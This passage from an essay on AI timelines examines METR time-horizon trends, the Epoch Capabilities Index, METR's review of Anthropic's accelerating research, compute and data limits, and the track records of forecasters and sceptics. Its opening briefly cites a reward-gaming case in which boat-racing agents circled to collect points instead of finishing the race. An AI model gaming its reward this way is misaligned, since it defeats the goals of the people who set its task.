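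The design would still matter for safety. Marblestone thinks language models learn roughly normal human values from their training text, while a system that learns only from rewards might pursue them in ways nobody intended. In one early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Byrnes says he would be slightly less worried about AI if he thought language models were enough to reach superintelligence.

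## Trends, AI-assisted AI research and their limits

Language models now do part of the work of AI research. If they speed it up, researchers could fix the models' weaknesses sooner, and the next ten years could bring far more progress than the last ten. The best evidence on this comes from trends in what models can do and from METR's close look at progress inside Anthropic.

### How METR measures time horizons

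In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds. Working out the rules for converting data from examples, then writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

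Models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores them. Because models fail more often on longer tasks, METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how steeply p falls each time t doubles. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

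Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The time horizon measured for any one model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The older task set contained few tasks long enough to test such a model, and METR often had to guess how long they would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Plausible errors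 could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Extending the line to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours. Getting there takes 6.2 doublings:

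| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | Time needed at 3.6 months each | Time needed at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Models would therefore reach a time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) in about September 2028 at the recent pace, or mid-2030 at the older one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to the same horizon and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace products.

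An error in the starting point matters less than a change of pace. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, models need 1.2 more doublings, which adds about four months at the recent pace. A return to seven-month doublings would add 21 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027 because of how companies divide their computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing for a model, a developer can give it 50 times as much and increase the total by only about half. Once it uses a large share, developers can no longer expand it that much without a large increase in total computing. Kinniment and colleagues' figures show no slowdown yet.

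Even if the trend continues, it does not predict superintelligence in September 2028, partly because the time horizon is the length of task that models complete only 50% of the time. In 2025, the length they completed 80% of the time was about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about five and a half hours. If the fitted curve also holds at the extreme, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes. METR expects reliability to follow a similar trend but says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks.

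Repeated attempts don't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also chose tasks that a program could score and that a newcomer could do from written instructions. Most real work depends on knowing the project, the people and the history. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If that gap were typical, 27 hours of a contractor's work would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, but they improved on these at a similar rate. In fields outside software, METR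 found similar trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Successive doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But nobody knows whether the tasks between 200 and 2,000 hours contain another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

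The most important objection is that an AI could do a year of routine work without being able to make a discovery. A programmer could spend 2,000 hours modernising a bank's software without having one original idea. The measure also doesn't work for discoveries, because METR needs a human completion time to place a task on the scale. Nobody had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in the 87 years before Claude Fable did, so there was no human time for that task. The trend therefore leaves out both successful discoveries and failures to make them.

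Checking whether models had reached a one-year horizon would be very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with year-long tasks of 2,000 hours each would take 200,000 hours, or a century of one person's work.

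### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time. A model gets a high score if it does well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. The ECI can cover more subjects than METR's tasks, but its units have no everyday meaning.

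Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain is about four months of progress at that rate.

A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence of how much better. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a comparison with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the scale. No measure of AI ability has this property, so a gain from 150 to 160 might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 160 to 170. This makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up, since the apparent acceleration could come from how the scale spaces difficult tasks.

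### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually see only the models a company releases. METR staff saw much more while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment and did not try the unreleased models itself.

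Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but those of unreleased models do not.

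Lewis's objection matters a lot for this estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later progress look faster than it was. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

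METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

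Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." The public evidence alone supports the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but the speedup could be modest. Anyone who accepts the figure of two is partly trusting METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, and performance was much weaker in METR's own tests of judgement.

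METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

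### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relied heavily on METR's assessment. The group had once called METR's time horizons the best benchmark for predicting very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. The three preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies.

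In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's estimate into a forecast as follows:

1. They took METR's central figures, a doubled pace of progress with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI.
2. They inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure fits a calculation in which AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.
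3. They took their existing computer model of AI development, which can produce many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by about this much in November 2026.
4. They looked at when each remaining future reached a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world.
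5. They compared the result with simpler extrapolations and then made an overall judgement.

The methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Computer model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
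| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, which would also require a large margin over the best humans.

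Lifland and colleagues say METR's estimate influenced them more than any other source, and the AI speed-up they calculate is sensitive to it. If progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI had caused 80% of that, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.2. At the high end, it would be about 2.4. When the forecasters required their model to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted arrival moved later, because this ruled out some of the fastest scenarios.

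The third step also has a weakness, because three months earlier the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the computer model. The world may be on one of the model's rare, very fast paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case those paths are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

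The simpler methods offer limited support. The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the computer model, and several of the others depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions. The simpler methods also extend trends in current research work to the point where people are no longer needed. If choosing a research direction is harder to automate than running experiments, the last part of that work could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

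### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

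Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. With the same amount of computing power, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when people work faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but emphasises that this is very uncertain.

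In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without help. METR's pilot study, which randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, is better controlled. But it compared two models on a single well-defined task, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

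### Work that AI cannot speed up

Bottlenecks could stop such gains from turning into faster progress. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 20% of the work a thousand times as fast, p is 0.2 and s is 1,000. The speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.0002), so the whole job goes only 25% faster. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the whole job goes about ten times as fast. The slow part soon takes up most of the time, whether it is a training run, a delivery of chips or a decision that only a person is allowed to make.

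This bottleneck formula can also reconcile the 12-fold speed-up that staff report with METR's twofold one. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the overall speed would double. Even infinitely fast AI could then raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2, unless it took over more of the work. Cotra's model fits the same two numbers about equally well, but it implies that raising researchers' speed from 12 to 100 times the old level would make discoveries almost three times as frequent again.

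The truth is probably somewhere between them. The bottleneck formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change how they work by writing more efficient experiments, testing ideas on smaller models, or thinking longer before using expensive chips. But there must be some limit, because nobody can learn how a large model behaves without ever training one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic result rules out the strictest view, that faster research labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. But he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at a large scale, so researchers could not find or use them without bigger training runs. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind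 this conclusion.

### Diminishing returns

A feedback loop can slow down even without bottlenecks. In Davidson's three-stage version, better AI does more research labour, which increases the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Imagine that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and that the first takes 12 months to build. If each new generation requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next ones take 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5. Progress keeps accelerating, and in principle any number of generations would fit into four years. But if each requires 2.5 times as much research, they take 15 months, then almost 19, then more than 23. There is no explosion in this second case because each generation takes longer than the last, even though AI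 still does the research much faster than people working at the original speed would.

Davidson says the METR report made him expect AI to automate AI research much sooner, but only moderately increased his confidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which yielded more progress for the same effort, and similar advances may not come regularly. He thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating after automation, but even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. At three times the normal pace, the nine years from 2027 to 2036 would bring 27 years' worth of progress.

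### An earlier dispute about the feedback loop

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon make research much faster. They estimated that the amount of thinking AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grew by about 4%. Once AI contributed as much to research as people did, total research effort would grow much faster. They also cited estimates that doubling research effort usually more than doubles the performance of software.

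A critic objected that the growth rates for AI and people are not comparable, because the AI figure includes better chips and more efficient programs while the figure for people leaves out the better tools that make them more productive. The sources of AI's growth also depend on each other, because investors would buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. The software estimates came from four narrow fields, and covered only ten years in one of them and four years in another.

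The critic also doubted that good test scores meant good research. In spring 2025, the best model scored about 25% on a new set of math problems, and OpenAI's large and expensive GPT-4.5 had disappointed users. At that time, the critic knew of no case in which language models had significantly sped up any part of science.

One of the essay's authors replied that most of these concerns were reasonable. He found it less plausible than he had a year earlier that AI would soon match humans, though he thought new methods might take over as old ones slowed. He accepted that benchmarks overstate usefulness and that slow steps can limit the gain from fast ones. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40%, and said the essay did not depend on such an explosion or on human-level AI by 2030.

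Progress sped up in the year after the disappointments of early 2025, so the critic was wrong to treat them as signs of a general slowdown, and the author was too ready to agree. The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted the claim that language models make no significant contribution to science. But the objection to comparing the growth of AI with the growth in human researchers is still sound. The evidence for a feedback loop is now stronger, because METR has studied AI research itself instead of four other kinds of software. However, that evidence comes from one company over about a year, and Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics. It is still as unclear as it was in 2025 whether the gains extend to work that is hard to check.

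### Computing power and algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outside estimates of the computation used had usually been too high.

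This weakens the argument that progress must stop when training runs can no longer grow. It also changes Cotra's calculation. If algorithms normally contribute 90% of progress, they need to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers would need to be about 4.5 times as productive for that, before allowing for diminishing returns.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a millionfold increase in computing power in less than eight years without buying more chips. But that is a long time for such rapid improvement to continue, and past improvements came while companies were also buying many more chips to test ideas on. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a company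 needs little of it for the final training run, it may need a great deal for the thousands of experiments that come first.

### Electricity, money and data to 2036

Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that runs of 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 2,000 times the upper limit Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models, so developers could train much larger models.

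Fourfold annual growth cannot continue to 2036, though, because it would mean a millionfold increase in ten years. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would roughly triple, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 1,200 in 2035. If AI's share of that electricity also tripled, and chips did 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, total computing power for AI would be about 260 times as large after ten years. That is average growth of about 75% a year, compared with 300% a year if computing power quadrupled annually.

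Money imposes a similar limit. If companies spent $1 trillion on computing for AI one year and tripled that amount every year after, within five years they would be spending more than the world economy now produces annually. After a few more years of rapid growth, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

The supply of human text is also finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, and that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. This matters less now that models produce much of their own training material through reinforcement learning, but they can do so easily only where a computer can check the results. In medicine or government, more computing power does not give models the experience they lack.

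Because of these limits, computing power is more likely to grow rapidly in the next few years than in the early 2030s. If AI has not automated most AI research by then, progress could slow, and superintelligence would be less likely to arrive in the later part of the decade than a simple extrapolation implies. If it has, better algorithms could keep progress going even with a nearly fixed supply of chips, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

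## How confident a sceptic can be about ten years

We can now compare many past forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Sceptics and enthusiasts have both made large mistakes.

### Mistakes on both sides

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, among other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

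Both groups also underestimated progress on three written tests. On average across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual result a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. If the questions had been independent, the combined results would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the errors look more like one big mistake than four separate ones.

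The forecasters were too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not just cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Enthusiasts have made wrong predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it wasn't, at least across the software industry. Amodei got the date wrong, but coding has moved in the direction he predicted, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

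The enthusiasts' best exhibit is an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in August 2021. It described each year up to 2026, and as Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) points out, it appeared before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
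|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is impressive for a story about a technology that few people were following. But the share of wrong predictions rose from about one in ten in the first two years to almost one in three in the year after, and a forecast for 2036 extends much further ahead.

Kokotajlo's later forecasts have also shifted. FutureSearch, whose own forecasters expected 2032, reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters first moved their dates later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs about a year and a half earlier, largely because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than they had assumed.

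### A sceptical forecast from 2025

Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. It is unusually useful because it contains a long list of specific predictions, and says what might prove them wrong:

| Prediction | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New GPT models would bring subtle improvements and meaningless benchmark gains | Wrong about the models that came out |
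| Models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic: the top score was about 41% |
| Longer reasoning would probably not lead to mathematics "being solved" | Looks doubtful after the results of 2026 |
| Agents would keep losing their way in long, complex tasks | Mostly wrong in software |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
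| Reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check | Unsettled |
| Even in mathematics, AI would probably not produce a paradigm shift | Right so far |
| Rival views would lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Language models would still be only tools in the 2030s | Too early to judge |

Part of Ruthenis's prediction about GPT models was that training them with roughly 1,000 or 10,000 times as much computing would achieve little, but companies have mostly improved their models in other ways. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Kokotajlo's group estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Ruthenis may therefore have been right that larger training runs would add little, but wrong about how much progress was possible without them.

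Ruthenis also made an exception for mathematics, writing that if AI solved it, the other predictions might no longer hold. Ruthenis doesn't define "solved", and many mathematical problems remain open. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of event the exception was meant to cover, so it would be odd to rely on the other predictions as much as before.

*A Bear Case* is much less sceptical about dates than about language models. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach and guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, which means 2030 to 2040. Someone who accepted the whole essay in 2025 would have had no grounds for ruling out superintelligence by 2036.

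### What a selected record can show

Both sides can support their case by picking examples from a list like this. Enthusiasts can cite the olympiad and sceptics can cite the radiologists, but neither example shows how often such forecasters are wrong. Forecasters can also become famous through luck. If 1,000 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, about one would get all ten right. Kokotajlo's predictions were too detailed for coin-flipping to explain their success, but we hear about that essay partly because it turned out well.

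A fairer test chooses the questions and forecasters in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one with 421 participants, most of them fairly junior people interested in AI, whom the publication AI Digest had recruited through X and its newsletter. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a set of programming problems they expected 88%, and models reached 80.9%. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

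Those who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-run forecasts than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about whether those scores are good evidence of general intelligence. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views about risks to humanity by 2100. So the olympiad result is a good reason to distrust a sceptic's forecast of the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to distrust a sceptic's forecast about superintelligence.

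The tournament also gives both sides reason for caution, because individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules gave similar answers on many questions because little was changing, but they give opposite answers on AI, where continuing the trend has been more accurate so far.

### What the surveys asked

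Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% did research in companies, and about 20% were students. Among those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents could choose their topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

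AAAI's question was about one method and mentioned no date, although Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun against Altman and Amodei. A researcher who thought scaling would fail but a new idea would work by 2030 would have been in the 76%. The answers also predate most of the progress in reasoning models, which came from a new kind of training as well as from scale.

Other surveys did ask about dates:

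| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest's forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
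| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as the expert panel | 2047 |

The 69-year gap between the first two rows is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The researchers' date for machines doing every task was also 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

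The 2026 panel is the most informative because its definition is precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. Their median forecast that it would happen by 2039, if it happened at all, was 25%. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, and the figure for 2036 would be somewhat lower. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

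Superintelligence is a higher bar than this, so the panel as a whole seems to think it unlikely by 2036. But the same experts are far from dismissing the idea, since they gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact comparable to the rise of humans.

The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress on some nearer-term questions. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 models would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. It happened within about a year of the survey, and the same happened with a second problem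 two months later. The experts may well have changed their minds since May.

### Benson-Tilsen's challenge

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to how people infer a date from current successes. They see that AI keeps succeeding at new kinds of task and conclude that it will soon succeed at tasks that require real creativity, even if they admit that it does much worse at those now. In the 2025 exchange with Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen asked, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??"

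A student who does better each year at exercises with known methods may still never do original research. In 2025 enthusiasts could point to little except models' progress on such exercises. They can now also point to the mathematical results of 2026, which are creative by most people's standards, and Demski was right to expect models to get better at unfamiliar mathematics. Extrapolating from past progress has therefore passed one serious test. But that test was in a field where computers can check the answers, and expecting models to learn to choose research questions or form new concepts requires another extrapolation of the same kind.

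Benson-Tilsen's second objection, in the earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, is to the common argument that AGI must be near because nothing obvious now stands in the way, or because it needs only one more ingredient, such as memory. A bridge stays up because someone designed it to carry the load, not because nobody can think of a reason for it to fall. Likewise, answering every known objection to language models would not give us a reason to think they will become superintelligent.

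The essay also describes a "missing update". When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, we should become more impressed with the machine, but we should also conclude that the task requires less general intelligence than we thought. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, expected chess to require general intelligence, and it didn't. Perhaps proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't either. But sceptics can say this after any achievement. To keep the point from becoming an excuse, they would have to name in advance some tasks, short of superintelligence, that would change their minds if a machine did them.

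### Whether researchers can find the missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen's positive argument is that a mind needs many separate ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them by trying an enormous number of designs over a very long time, with constant feedback on which ones worked. Benson-Tilsen argues that humans have found few such ideas, and that those are not very impressive.

Another participant compared AI research to whack-a-mole, in which researchers fix one weakness and another appears. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it favoured the researchers, because they can fail and try again as often as they like. (Demski thinks safety research is different, because after a first serious failure with a superintelligence there might be no chance to try again.) AI companies had already changed their methods twice in a few years, adding training on human preferences in 2022 and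 reasoning models in 2024. Demski also argued that researchers don't have to fix every weakness themselves, only enough for AI to take over the work.

Both arguments are reasonable, and a calculation shows where they part. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which extend the earlier calculation for one or two missing ideas to any number. At an average rate of λ ideas a year, the chance of getting at least k of them in t years is:

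1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Demski's two changes of method suggest a rate of about one idea every two years. The table gives the chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years at that rate and at twice that rate:

| Ideas missing | One every two years | One every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | More than 99% |
| 5 | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 0.3% |

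The answer depends almost entirely on how many ideas are missing, which nobody knows. Benson-Tilsen would also say that the rate is far too high, because the ideas that matter are much deeper than a new training method, and most researchers never have one, though a few have one in a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen therefore doubts that AI assistance would speed up the search by much more than a factor of two. But even a doubling could matter a lot. In the table, it raises the chance from 3% to 54% when ten ideas are missing.

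The evolutionary comparison is a weaker argument about time than it looks. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to produce birds, but the Wright brothers built an aeroplane in a few years. Engineers can aim at a goal, copy what works and skip the parts that only a living body needs. But the people who built aeroplanes could watch birds fly, and nobody can yet observe most of what a brain does when it has an idea.

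The two of them ended up far apart. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce it by then. In the earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen gave 3–10% for the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075. Demski admitted that, over the previous few years, his median for superintelligence had moved between less than ten years away and decades away, depending heavily on whom he had talked to last. The same is probably true of many people who produce such numbers.

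### The low prior for enormous change

A more general reason for doubt is that changes on this scale almost never happen. The philosopher Dan Williams puts this first among the reasons for scepticism, saying that "crazy things rarely happen" and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't set a starting probability. If we count agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as the two comparable changes in our species' roughly 300,000 years, there has been an average of one every 15,000 decades. To raise a chance that small to 28%, we would need evidence about 6,000 times as likely if superintelligence is coming as if it isn't. If we count only the past 300 years, there has been one such change in 30 decades, and evidence 11 times as likely would be enough.

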